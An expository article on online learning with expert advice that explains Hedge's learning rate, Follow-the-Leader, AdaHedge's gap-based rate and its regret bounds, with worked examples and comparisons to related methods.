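# AdaHedge and other adaptive learning rates: matching the best regret on both random and worst-case losses

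## What is the learning rate in Hedge, and why is it hard to set?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, where a learner makes decisions one after another and sees the outcome of each before making the next. The learner can draw on K sources of predictions or actions, called experts, such as weather models, trading rules or fixed choices. Every expert incurs a loss in every round, and the learner tries to keep its total loss close to that of the expert that turns out best. The standard method, Hedge (also called exponential weights), gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up. The learning rate sets how fast the weights shrink. It is hard to set because the right value depends on data the learner has not seen yet. AdaHedge and related methods look for a good value as the data come in.

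### The game and its score

The game runs for T rounds. At the start of a round the learner picks weights w_1, ..., w_K, which are nonnegative and add up to one. A vector of losses then arrives, one number between 0 and 1 for each expert, and the learner's own loss is the weighted average

h_t = sum over k of w_k loss_k.

The learner can be thought of as dividing a unit of money among the experts. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave AdaHedge its present form, offers another interpretation, in which the learner follows one expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and h_t is the expected loss. Either way, the learner then sees the losses of all the experts, even those with almost no weight.

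Write L_k for the total loss of expert k so far, L_best for the smallest of these totals and H_T for the learner's total after T rounds. The regret is

R_T = H_T - L_best.

If the best expert loses 3,000 over 10,000 rounds and the learner loses 3,100, the learner's regret is 100. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average regret per round goes to zero.

When losses are random, a learner can also be judged by its pseudo-regret, which is its expected total loss minus the expected total loss of the expert with the smallest expected loss. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret and can be much smaller. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of experts whose losses are all fair coin flips. All the experts have the same expected loss, so every learner has a pseudo-regret of zero. Expected regret is still positive, because it compares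 the learner with whichever of the K experts turned out to be luckiest, and the learner can't know in advance which one that will be. Many authors prefer pseudo-regret for random data because it excludes this luck.

### From losses to weights

Hedge with learning rate eta gives expert k the weight

w_k = exp(-eta L_k) / (sum over j of exp(-eta L_j)).

Suppose ten experts start with equal weight, and one now has 10 units less loss than each of the other nine. At a learning rate of 0.043, the leader holds about 15% of the weight, not much more than the 10% it started with, while at a rate of 1 it holds 99.96%. At the lower rate, it needs a lead of about 100 units to reach 89%.

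As the rate goes to zero the weights stay uniform forever. As it goes to infinity all the weight moves to the expert with the smallest total loss, with an even split in case of a tie. That limit is an algorithm in its own right, Follow-the-Leader (FTL), and it involves no tuning at all. (Bayes' rule is also a case of Hedge, with a rate of 1 and the negative log-likelihood as the loss.)

### Splitting the regret in two

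Hedge's loss is awkward to add up over rounds, so proofs usually go through a slightly smaller quantity that adds up neatly, the mix loss:

m_t = -(1/eta) ln(sum over k of w_k exp(-eta loss_k)).

By Jensen's inequality, the mix loss m_t is at most h_t, and the two are equal when all experts have the same loss. De Rooij and colleagues call the difference, delta_t = h_t - m_t, the mixability gap, and write D_T for its sum over T rounds. Take two experts with equal weights and losses 0 and 1, so that h_t is 0.5. At a learning rate of 1, the mix loss is 0.380 and the gap is 0.120. At a rate of 0.1 the gap is only 0.0125, and as the rate goes to infinity it rises to 0.5. The gap also shrinks as the weights concentrate on one expert. With 99% of the weight on the expert whose loss is 0, the gap at a rate of 1 is below 0.004.

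The neat addition comes about as follows. Let W_t be the sum over experts of exp(-eta L_k) after t rounds, so that W_0 = K. The sum inside the logarithm of m_t is then exactly W_t / W_(t-1). Adding the logarithms over all rounds cancels everything except the two ends, and the total mix loss is

M_T = -(1/eta) ln(W_T / K).

Now W_T is a sum of K terms, of which the largest is exp(-eta L_best). It therefore lies between that term and K times that term, which gives

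L_best <= M_T <= L_best + (ln K)/eta.

So the total mix loss tracks the best expert to within a fixed amount, however long the game goes on. The regret splits accordingly:

R_T = (M_T - L_best) + D_T.

This identity holds for any data, and most of the theory of adaptive rates relies on it. The term M_T - L_best is the regret from starting without knowing which expert to trust. It is at most (ln K)/eta and shrinks as the rate increases. D_T is the regret from holding a mixture while the experts disagree, and a high rate can make it large. For FTL, M_T equals L_best, so the whole regret is D_T.

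### The best fixed rate

To turn the identity into a guarantee one needs a ceiling on D_T. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random variables confined to an interval, supplies one: for losses between 0 and 1 the gap in any round is at most eta/8. Adding up T rounds gives

R_T <= (ln K)/eta + eta T/8.

As eta increases, one term shrinks and the other grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at eta = sqrt(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes sqrt(T ln K / 2).

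For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the rate is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, with just under 54 from each term. On any data, the learner therefore does at most about 0.011 worse per round, on average, than the best of the ten experts. Setting the rate too high or too low by a factor of two raises the bound only to 134, but a factor of ten raises it to 542.

This rate minimizes the bound, but another rate may do better on the data at hand. Seldin's first analysis of Hedge uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma, and it recommends exactly half the rate, sqrt(2 ln K / T), with a bound twice as large. Both calculations depend on the losses only through their range.

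Hedge's worst-case bound leaves little room for improvement. If every loss is an independent fair coin flip, any algorithm has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest of K experts does better. Seldin gives the classical result that the luckiest expert's expected advantage approaches sqrt(T ln K / 2) as T and K grow. This equals Hedge's bound, including the constant, a match he calls "extremely rare".

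The match is exact only in the limit, as T and K grow. For the ten experts and 10,000 rounds above, each expert's total loss is roughly a normal draw with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. The smallest of ten such draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations, or 77 units, below the mean. Every algorithm therefore has some loss sequence on which its regret is at least about 77, while Hedge guarantees at most 107. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves an explicit lower bound for finite games, which holds for T of at least 7 and K up to exp(T/3) and has the right constant in the limit. Its correction terms are so large that the bound is negative at K = 10 and T = 10,000, so the normal calculation is more useful there. The order of growth still matches outside the limit, because no algorithm can guarantee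 a regret that grows more slowly than sqrt(T ln K).

### When the length of the game is unknown

The recommended rate depends on T, the number of rounds, which the learner often doesn't know in advance. Suppose the learner sets the rate to 0.043, the recommended value for 10,000 rounds, but the game lasts a million. The term (ln K)/eta stays at 54 and eta T/8 grows to about 5,365, so the regret bound is about 5,400. Setting the rate for a million rounds would have given a bound of 1,073.

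The doubling trick handles an unknown horizon. The learner divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, uses the best fixed rate for each block's length, and restarts from uniform weights at the end of each block. Regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets within the blocks, because no single expert can do better overall than the best expert in each block. The block bounds form a geometric series whose sum is at most sqrt(2)/(sqrt(2) - 1), or about 3.4, times the bound for a known horizon, a result Seldin leaves as an exercise. In the running example, this gives a bound of about 366 instead of 107. The trick also works for other unknown quantities, such as the loss of the best expert. The learner sets a limit on the quantity and restarts with twice the limit once it is reached. The drawback is that every restart discards the information about the experts stored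 in the weights.

A smoother remedy lowers the rate a little in every round. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, call this version Decreasing Hedge, to distinguish it from Constant Hedge with its one rate for a known horizon. They recall a bound for decreasing rates, in which the last rate takes the place of eta in the first term and the sum of all the rates replaces eta T in the second:

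R_T <= (ln K)/eta_T + (1/8)(eta_1 + ... + eta_T).

With eta_t = 2 sqrt(ln K / t), each part is at most sqrt(T ln K)/2, so the regret is at most sqrt(T ln K) for every T at once. In the running example that is about 152, less than half of what the doubling trick guarantees and only a factor of sqrt(2) above the bound for a known horizon. The kind of data matters much more than whether the horizon is known.

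### Data that call for opposite rates

De Rooij and colleagues use the following sequence as the worst case for Follow-the-Leader (FTL). Two experts have losses (1/2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. In the first round the experts are tied, so FTL splits its weight evenly and loses 1/4. Expert 2 now leads by 1/2, so FTL puts all its weight on expert 2, which loses 1 in the second round. Expert 1 then leads by 1/2, so FTL switches to expert 1, which loses 1 in the third round. FTL loses 1 in every round after the first, while each expert loses 1 only every other round, so after T rounds the regret is about T/2. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, give nearly the same sequence and credit it to Kalai and Vempala. They address the problem by adding random noise to each expert's total loss before picking the leader.

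Hedge performs well on the sequence if its learning rate is low. The two totals always differ by half a unit, so the leader always has weight 1/(1 + exp(-eta/2)), and it always has the larger loss in the next round. When the rate is small, Hedge's regret therefore grows by almost exactly eta/8 per round. This is the most that Hoeffding's lemma allows, so regret can grow as fast as the eta T/8 term in the bound.

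On the easiest data, expert 1 loses 0 and expert 2 loses 1 in every round. FTL splits its weight in the first round, loses 1/2, and loses nothing after that. Hedge keeps some weight on expert 2, so it loses a little in every round. These losses add up to roughly (ln 2)/eta, the full value of the bound's other term. The regrets over 1,000 rounds are as follows, where 0.0745 is the rate the fixed-rate formula gives for two experts and 1,000 rounds.

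| Learning rate | Regret on the alternating losses | Regret when expert 1 always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 70 |
| 0.0745 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 123 | 1.0 |
| infinite (FTL) | 500 | 0.5 |

The prescribed rate keeps regret within its guarantee of 18.6 on both sequences, but it is far from the best choice on either. A longer game requires a lower prescribed rate, so on the easy sequence the regret of Hedge with that rate grows like sqrt(T), while FTL's stays at 1/2.

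Easy data need not be so regular. Suppose the loss vectors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the best expert's expected loss is smaller than the other's by a suboptimality gap Delta. FTL can follow the wrong expert after n rounds only if that expert's total is at least as good as the best expert's by then. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than exp(-n Delta^2 / 2). Summing over all n, in a geometric series, bounds the expected number of wrong rounds, and each of them costs Delta in expectation. The pseudo-regret is thus at most

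Delta / (1 - exp(-Delta^2 / 2)),

an expression without T in it. For a gap of 0.1 it is about 20, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. Seldin sets the general version, for K experts, as an exercise.

The expected regret stays bounded as well. De Rooij and colleagues prove that FTL's regret is at most the number of times the leader changes. When one expert is clearly best, the leader changes only finitely many times, and the same geometric series bounds the expected number of changes. FTL can even be the best possible strategy when losses are random. Kotłowski, in *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting*, showed that if each expert draws its binary losses independently from its own distribution, no strategy has a smaller expected regret under the worst-case distributions. This result does not cover alternating losses, on which FTL performs very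 badly.

An intermediate rate does not resolve the conflict. At a rate of 1, the learner does nearly as well as FTL on the easy sequence, but its regret on the alternating sequence still grows in proportion to T, though with a smaller constant. De Rooij and colleagues note that, in general, a rate between the extremes may fail to give small regret on favourable data and also destroy the worst-case guarantee.

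### Stochastic and adversarial losses

Losses are stochastic when the loss vectors are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. Losses are adversarial when the analysis assumes nothing about them beyond their range, so a guarantee has to hold for every sequence, including one designed by an opponent who knows the algorithm. Because past losses determine Hedge's weights, such an opponent can work out the worst sequence before the game starts. Seldin gives weather as an example of a stochastic environment, since it is uncertain but does not act against the forecaster, and spam filtering as an adversarial one, since senders change their messages to get past the filter. The adversarial analysis is useful even without an opponent, because it also covers data that drift or that depend on their own past in ways the learner cannot model.

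A learner who knew which heading applied would have an easy choice: FTL for stochastic losses with a clear gap, Hedge with the prescribed rate for adversarial ones. The aim of the work on adaptive rates is to do well under both without being told, and the usual name for it is "best of both worlds". Concretely, it asks one algorithm for a regret of order sqrt(T ln K) on every sequence, and for a regret that stops growing when the losses are stochastic and one expert is clearly best. (Weaker conditions than a clear gap, such as the Bernstein condition, allow regret rates in between.)

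The fixed-rate analysis falls short of this because it replaces D_T in advance with its upper bound, eta T/8. That bound is accurate on the alternating losses. On the easy sequence, however, D_T stops growing once the weights have settled on expert 1, so a rate set low to guard against the bound only adds regret. The learner can compute each delta_t as soon as it sees the round's losses, so it does not have to guess which case applies. AdaHedge lowers its rate only as fast as the observed D_T grows.

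## How does AdaHedge choose its learning rate?

In round t, AdaHedge uses the learning rate

eta_t = ln K / D_(t-1),

where D_(t-1) is the sum of the mixability gaps of all earlier rounds. The formula needs no horizon, no range for the losses and no tuning constant. Several earlier methods also derived the rate from the data, but they used quantities that only bound the gap.

### Rates that follow the best expert or the variance

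The bound for a fixed rate contains the term eta T/8, which charges the learner the same amount for every round, whatever happens in it. Auer and Gentile, in *Adaptive and Self-Confident On-Line Learning Algorithms*, replaced the number of rounds with the loss of the best expert so far. In their setting the learner predicts a binary label by averaging the experts' predictions, and an expert loses 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let L_best be the smallest total loss before the current round. Expert k gets a weight proportional to exp(-eta_t L_k), with

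eta_t = -ln(1 - eps_t), where eps_t = min{1/4, sqrt(2 ln K / L_best)}.

The rate stays at 0.288 until the best expert has made 32 ln K mistakes, which is about 74 for ten experts. After that it falls roughly like sqrt(2 ln K / L_best). The regret is at most

2 sqrt(2 L_best ln K) + (9/2) (ln K) ln(1 + L_best) + 6 ln K + 1.

The leading factor of 2 sqrt(2), about 2.83, improved on the factor of 3.33 that earlier work had proved for the doubling trick. A journal version followed in 2002, with Cesa-Bianchi as a third author.

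Like this method, AdaHedge recomputes all the weights from the total losses when the learning rate changes, as if the current rate had applied since the first round, instead of multiplying the old weights by a new factor. Auer and Gentile call this recomputation "quite essential for the analysis".

A small L_best is only one way for data to be easy. Suppose expert 1 loses 1/2 in every round and expert 2 loses 1. The choice is obvious after a few rounds, yet L_best grows by 1/2 per round and the rate keeps falling. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, tied the rate to a quantity that levels off in such a case. Draw an expert at random, with the learner's weights as probabilities. The variance of its loss is

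v_t = sum over k of w_k (loss_k - h_t)^2,

and V_T is the sum of these variances over T rounds. The variance is zero when all experts have the same loss, and close to zero when one expert holds nearly all the weight. It matters because the mixability gap is about eta v_t / 2 when the rate is small. Hoeffding's eta/8 corresponds to v_t = 1/4, the largest variance possible for losses between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the gap is at most (e - 2) eta v_t, or 0.718 eta v_t, as long as the rate times the range of the losses does not exceed 1. For losses between 0 and 1 their rate is

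eta_t = min{1, 1.07 sqrt(ln K / V_(t-1))},

and the regret is at most

4 sqrt(V_T ln K) + 2 ln K + 1/2.

A bound of this kind is called second-order because its main term contains a sum of squares. A first-order bound, like Auer and Gentile's, contains a sum of losses, and a zero-order bound contains only the number of rounds and the range.

V_T depends on the learner's weights, so you can't read it directly from the losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore also derive a bound that uses the best expert's total loss, L_best. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 4 sqrt(L_best (T - L_best)/T ln K) + 39 max{1, ln K}. The main term is small when L_best is close to 0 or T.

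### A budget for the gap

The variance enters these formulas only because it bounds the mixability gap, and the learner can observe the gap itself. Van Erven, Koolen and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Hedge*, built the first AdaHedge on this observation. It runs ordinary Hedge at a rate of 1 and adds up the gaps. When their sum exceeds the budget

(1/eta + 1/(e - 1)) ln K,

the algorithm divides the rate by a constant phi, resets the weights to uniform and the sum to zero, and starts a new segment with the larger budget that goes with the lower rate.

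The main part of the budget, (ln K)/eta, is an upper bound on M_T - L_best, the learner's regret in mix loss. A segment therefore ends once the total mixability gap has grown past this bound. With ten experts and a rate of 1, the budget is 3.64. Each round adds at most 1/8, so the segment lasts at least 30 rounds. At a rate of 1/2, the budget is 5.95 and each round adds at most 1/16, so the segment lasts at least 96 rounds. On easy data the gaps shrink toward zero and the budget never runs out, so the rate stays the same.

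The rate also cannot fall too far. Van Erven and colleagues prove that the summed gap of a segment with a rate of at most 1 is no more than (eta L_best + ln K)/(e - 1). The budget can therefore run out only while eta is at least sqrt((e - 1) ln K / L_best), which is of the same order as the rate obtained by tuning with L_best. If the budget has just run out in the first segment, the main term of the regret bound is 1.53 sqrt(L_best ln K). Later segments multiply this term by phi sqrt(phi^2 - 1)/(phi - 1). The factor is smallest, at 3.33, when phi is the golden ratio, and halving the rate instead (phi = 2) gives 3.46. The leading constant is thus about 5.1 at best, well above Auer and Gentile's 2.83, and much of the difference is due to the restarts.

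### The rule without restarts

De Rooij and colleagues removed the restarts. They set the learning rate eta_t to ln K / D_(t-1), where D_(t-1) is the sum of the gaps from earlier rounds. The gap is never negative, so the rate falls gradually and never rises. In each round, the learner computes eta_t and uses it with the total losses to compute the weights. After incurring its loss h_t, it computes the mix loss m_t with the same rate and weights and adds the gap h_t - m_t to D. While D is zero, the rate is infinite, so AdaHedge acts as Follow-the-Leader (FTL), and the mix loss of a round is the increase in L_best.

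The best fixed learning rate makes (ln K)/eta equal to eta T/8. AdaHedge replaces eta T/8 with D_(t-1), the gap that has built up before round t, so its rule can be written as (ln K)/eta_t = D_(t-1). This equality holds in every round, however long the game lasts.

If every gap were as large as Hoeffding's lemma allows, AdaHedge would have about the same learning rate as Decreasing Hedge. A gap of eta_t/8 raises D^2 by about 2 D eta_t/8, which is (ln K)/4, so after t rounds D would be about sqrt(t ln K)/2 and the rate about 2 sqrt(ln K / t). When the gaps are smaller, the rate stays higher.

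### Three rounds by hand

Take two experts with losses (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so that ln K is 0.693.

In round 1 the learning rate is infinite and the experts are tied, so each has weight 0.5. The learner loses 0.5. Expert 2 loses nothing, so the smallest total loss stays at 0. The mix loss is therefore 0, and the gap is 0.5. The next learning rate is 0.693/0.5, or 1.386.

Expert 1 starts round 2 with a total loss of 1, and expert 2 with 0. The learning rate is 1.386, so their weights are in the ratio exp(-1.386) = 0.25 to 1, which makes them 0.2 and 0.8. Expert 1 loses 1 again and expert 2 loses 0, so the learner loses 0.2. The mix loss is -(1/1.386) ln(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 0.117. The gap between the learner's loss and the mix loss is 0.083, which raises D to 0.583 and lowers the next learning rate to ln 2 / 0.583 = 1.189.

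In round 3, expert 1 has a total loss of 2 and its weight has fallen to 0.085. Expert 2 loses 1, so the learner loses 0.915. The mix loss is 0.851, the gap is 0.064, and the learning rate for round 4 is 1.072.

| Round | Rate | Weights | Losses | Hedge loss | Mix loss | Gap | D after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.583 |
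| 3 | 1.189 | 0.085, 0.915 | 0, 1 | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.064 | 0.647 |

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the gap by 0.173 in round 2 and 0.149 in round 3, about twice the actual values. A large loss need not mean a large gap. In round 3, the learner loses almost a full unit, but the gap is small because nearly all its weight is on one expert.

The learner's total loss is 1.615 and the better expert's is 1, so the regret is 0.615. The total mix loss M_T is 0.968, slightly less than the better expert's loss L_best. With a fixed rate, M_T is always at least L_best. With a falling rate it can be lower, which does no harm because a smaller M_T only reduces the regret.

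On the previous section's sequence where one expert loses 0 and the other loses 1 in every round, D levels off at 0.64, the learning rate settles at 1.09 and AdaHedge's total regret over 1,000 rounds is 0.84. The regret was 9.6 with the best fixed rate for 1,000 rounds and 0.5 with FTL. On the alternating losses, AdaHedge's rate falls to about 0.053 and its regret is 13.2, compared with 9.5 for the fixed rate and 500 for FTL. AdaHedge does somewhat worse there than Hedge with a well-chosen rate, but it can be run without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

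### Rounding errors

The rule takes only a few lines to program, and de Rooij and colleagues print a MATLAB version that guards against rounding errors. At a learning rate of 1, an expert with a total loss of 3,000 contributes exp(-3000), which a computer stores as zero. If every expert's total is that large, computing the weights means dividing zero by zero. The program therefore subtracts the smallest total from every total before taking exponentials, so the leader always contributes exp(0) = 1, and adds it back when computing the mix loss.

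When the learning rate is infinite, the program splits the weight evenly among the current leaders. To find the gap h_t - m_t, it computes the total mix loss at the current rate with and without the new round, and takes the difference as m_t. When the totals are large and the gap is tiny, rounding can make the computed gap slightly negative. Jensen's inequality rules this out for the true gap, so the program replaces any negative value with zero.

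### Regret is at most twice D_T

The proof that AdaHedge works on all data starts with the mix loss. For Hedge with a fixed rate eta, write M_t(eta) for the total mix loss after t rounds, which is

M_t(eta) = -(1/eta) ln((1/K) sum over k of exp(-eta L_k)).

This is a softened minimum of the experts' total losses. It approaches their average as eta goes to zero and the smallest of them as eta goes to infinity. It never increases as eta grows, again by Jensen's inequality. At the end of the worked example, the totals are 2 and 1, so the average is 1.5, the minimum is 1, and M_3(1.189) is 1.359.

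AdaHedge computes its weights from the total losses and the current rate only. Its mix loss in round t is therefore the same as that of a learner who had used eta_t from the start:

m_t = M_t(eta_t) - M_(t-1)(eta_t).

The previous rate was at least as high, so M_(t-1)(eta_(t-1)) is no larger than M_(t-1)(eta_t), and

m_t <= M_t(eta_t) - M_(t-1)(eta_(t-1)).

Summing over the rounds cancels everything except M_T(eta_T). So a learner whose rate falls over time has no more mix loss than one who uses the final rate throughout. De Rooij and colleagues credit this lemma to Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2005), and Györfi and Ottucsák (2007) give an essentially equivalent bound.

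For a fixed rate, the total mix loss exceeds L_best by at most (ln K)/eta. For AdaHedge's final rate, (ln K)/eta_T is D_(T-1) by definition. Hence

M_T <= L_best + D_(T-1) <= L_best + D_T.

The identity R_T = (M_T - L_best) + D_T then gives

R_T <= 2 D_T.

In the worked example, the chain of mix losses is 0.968 <= 1.359 <= 1.583, and the regret of 0.615 is below 2 D_T = 1.294. The factor of 2 is sometimes unnecessary. On the alternating losses, the mix loss is exactly 1/2 in every round after the first, so after an even number of rounds M_T equals L_best and the regret is D_T.

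### How fast D_T can grow

The rest of the proof bounds D_T, and it works with the square of D because the rule turns the increase of the square into something simple. Since D_(t-1) = (ln K)/eta_t,

D_t^2 - D_(t-1)^2 = 2 D_(t-1) delta_t + delta_t^2 = 2 (ln K) delta_t/eta_t + delta_t^2.

For losses between 0 and 1 the gap is at most 1, so delta_t^2 is at most delta_t. Adding up the rounds gives

D_T^2 <= 2 (ln K) (sum over t of delta_t/eta_t) + D_T.

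Rounds with an infinite learning rate add nothing to the sum, because D_(t-1) is zero in those rounds. The remaining step is to bound the ratio of the mixability gap to the learning rate.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the ratio by 1/8, which is enough to prove the worst-case guarantee. It gives D_T^2 <= (T ln K)/4 + D_T, so D_T is at most sqrt(T ln K)/2 + 1 and the regret is at most sqrt(T ln K) + 2. This regret bound is 2 higher than that of Decreasing Hedge, for any horizon and any number of experts.

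A bound that also reflects easy data needs the variance. Bernstein's inequality, which uses a variable's variance as well as its range, gives

delta_t <= ((exp(eta_t) - eta_t - 1)/eta_t) v_t.

For small rates the factor in front of v_t is close to eta_t/2, but it grows exponentially, and AdaHedge's rate can be large. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoided the problem by capping the rate. De Rooij and colleagues show instead that Bernstein's inequality implies

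delta_t/eta_t <= v_t/2 + delta_t/3

at every rate. This looks circular, since the gap appears on both sides, but the extra term only affects the smaller parts of the final bound. In exchange, the factor on the variance drops from 0.718 to 1/2, and there is no need for a cap.

Rearranging shows that the claim holds if

(3 - x) exp(x) <= 3 + 2x + x^2/2 for all x >= 0.

In the power series of the left-hand side, the coefficient of x^n is (3 - n)/n!. The first three terms are 3 + 2x + x^2/2, the cubic term is zero, and all later terms are negative, so the inequality holds.

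Putting the new bound on the ratio into the sum gives a quadratic inequality in D_T:

D_T^2 <= V_T ln K + ((2/3) ln K + 1) D_T.

An inequality of the form D^2 <= a + bD implies D <= sqrt(a) + b. Since the regret is at most 2 D_T,

R_T <= 2 sqrt(V_T ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2.

In short games, the constant terms make up most of the bound. For the three rounds above, V_T is 0.488 and the bound is 4.1, far above the actual regret of 0.615. As the game gets longer, the bound depends mainly on the first term, which is at most sqrt(T ln K) because the variance never exceeds 1/4 and so V_T is at most T/4. If the weights settle on one expert quickly enough, V_T stops growing and so does the regret, which is why AdaHedge can have bounded regret on random losses.

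*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) treats choosing among language models as an online learning problem with few annotated examples, and bases its learning rate on AdaHedge's. It uses the link between gap and variance to replace AdaHedge's gaps with a variance estimate. With so few examples, a handful of noisy ones can badly distort that estimate, so the method multiplies the number of rounds by a bias-adjusted estimate of the average variance.

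### A bound from the best expert's loss

The variance V_T still depends on the learner's own weights. To remove it, note that a loss between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so v_t <= h_t (1 - h_t). The function x(1 - x) is concave, so the sum over rounds is largest when the learner's loss H_T is spread evenly:

V_T <= H_T (T - H_T)/T.

If H_T is below L_best the regret is negative and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise H_T lies between L_best and L_best + 2 D_T, by the result above, and therefore

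V_T <= L_best (T - L_best)/T + 2 D_T.

The extra 2 D_T goes into the linear term of the quadratic inequality, whose coefficient rises from (2/3) ln K + 1 to (8/3) ln K + 1. Solving as before gives

R_T <= 2 sqrt((L_best (T - L_best)/T) ln K) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

The main term is largest when L_best = T/2, where it equals sqrt(T ln K). The table compares the bounds for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, where Hedge with the fixed rate guarantees a regret of at most 107 whatever the best expert's loss.

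| Loss of the best expert | AdaHedge | Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Auer and Gentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 90 | 15 |
| 100 | 44 | 150 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 272 | 222 |
| 3,000 | 153 | 368 | 333 |
| 5,000 | 166 | 393 | 407 |

AdaHedge's bound is below 107 only when the best expert loses less than about a tenth of the rounds, or more than nine tenths. These are guarantees, and the actual regret can be much lower. The bound depends on L_best alone, so it is the same whether the best expert is far ahead of the others or barely ahead.

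AdaHedge lowers the leading constant of the 2007 bound from 4 to 2. De Rooij and colleagues note that the lemma on falling rates alone lowers it to 2.83, because the 2007 proof added about twice (ln K)/eta to the bound to account for the changing rate. Gerchinovitz had already reached 2.63 in 2011. The rest of the improvement comes from a sharper use of Bernstein's inequality, with a rate based on the gap itself.

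The journal version of the paper, from 2014, proves the bound for losses of any range. The number of rounds disappears from it, and L_best (T - L_best)/T becomes

S (L_plus - L_best)(L_best - L_minus)/(L_plus - L_minus),

where L_plus adds up the largest loss in each round, L_minus adds up the smallest, and S is the widest range in any single round. De Rooij and colleagues call such a bound timeless, because rounds in which all experts have the same loss leave it unchanged. Their example is an investor whose advisers check a portfolio constantly but rarely recommend a trade. If ten experts disagree in only 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, a companion bound based on the range of each round limits the regret to 53. For disagreement in every round the figure is 157.

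All these bounds assume that every expert starts with the same weight. De Rooij and colleagues hoped to replace ln K with ln(1/pi_k), where pi_k is the starting weight of expert k, so that a learner could compete closely with an expert it favoured from the outset even among very many others. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) adapts their proof to unequal starting weights and to losses of any size. The regret against expert k is at most

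(sqrt(5)/2) (1 + ln(1/pi_k)) sqrt(sum over t of r_t^2),

where r_t is the range of the losses in round t. The logarithm now stands outside the square root. For ten equally weighted experts the factor in front of the root of the summed squares is 3.69, while the original analysis has sqrt(ln 10), or 1.52, plus a term proportional to the widest range. The new bound has no such separate term, and it holds for every expert at once, although the rate that would suit each one best depends on its starting weight.

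## How small is AdaHedge's regret when the losses are random?

AdaHedge's regret can reach about sqrt(T ln K) on worst-case data, but on random data with one clearly best expert it stops growing. For example, if there are ten experts and the best one's expected loss is 0.1 below that of every other, a proof by Wouter Koolen, one of AdaHedge's designers, shows that the pseudo-regret stays below about 191 for any number of rounds. The constant depends on how easy the random losses are, and judging them by the suboptimality gap alone can make them seem much harder than they are.

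### What makes random losses easy

Suppose the loss vectors are independent draws from one distribution, with losses between 0 and 1, and let expert b have the smallest expected loss. The excess loss of expert k in a round is

x_k = loss_k - loss_b.

Although x_k can be negative in any one round, its expectation is never negative. The strictest condition is a suboptimality gap, meaning that E[x_k] is at least some Delta > 0 for every expert k other than b.

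The gap leaves out how noisy the difference between two experts is. Write mu for E[x_k] and s for E[x_k^2]. After n rounds expert k trails expert b by about n mu, give or take random fluctuations of about sqrt(n s). The trend outgrows the fluctuations after roughly s/mu^2 rounds. A learner who follows expert k until then loses mu per round more than expert b, or about s/mu in total. The Massart condition puts a ceiling c on exactly this ratio:

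E[x_k^2] <= c E[x_k] for every expert k.

A gap implies the Massart condition with c = 1/Delta. The excess loss lies between -1 and 1, so its square is at most 1, and

E[x_k^2] <= 1 = (1/Delta) Delta <= (1/Delta) E[x_k].

The first inequality is an equality only if the two experts' losses differ by a full unit in every round, so 1/Delta is often larger than necessary. For example, if two experts independently lose 1 with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55, their losses differ in about half the rounds, and c is 5.05 instead of 1/Delta = 10. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that when there is a gap, the condition also holds with c = 1 + 2a/Delta, where a is the best expert's expected loss. This is 1.4 when a = 0.02 and Delta = 0.1. If the best expert's loss is always 0, c is at most 1, regardless of the gap.

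The condition can also hold with a small c when the gap is too small to be useful. Mourtada and Gaïffas give the example of classification with bounded label noise. Suppose each expert is a rule that sorts e-mails into two classes and loses 1 for every wrong label. Each label the learner sees is wrong with probability 0.1, and expert b always picks the true class. Expert k disagrees with b on a fraction q of the e-mails. Where they disagree, exactly one of them loses 1, so E[x_k^2] = q. Expert k is the one that loses with probability 0.9, so E[x_k] = 0.9q - 0.1q = 0.8q. The ratio E[x_k^2]/E[x_k] is 1.25 for every q. If some expert disagrees with b on only one e-mail in a thousand, the gap is 0.0008 and 1/Delta is 1,250, a thousand times the true constant. An expert this close to the best is hard to rule out, but following it adds very little loss.

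The Bernstein condition is looser still. It has two parameters, a constant B and an exponent kappa between 0 and 1, and requires

E[x_k^2] <= B E[x_k]^kappa for every expert k.

At kappa = 1, the Bernstein condition is the Massart condition with c = B. At kappa = 0 and B = 1, it holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so it doesn't restrict them. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven) constructs losses for every exponent in between. Expert b always loses 1/2. For kappa = 1/2, another expert loses 1/2 + d with probability (1 + d^3)/2 and 1/2 - d otherwise. Its excess loss over b has mean d^4 and mean square d^2, which is the square root of d^4, so the condition holds with B = 1.

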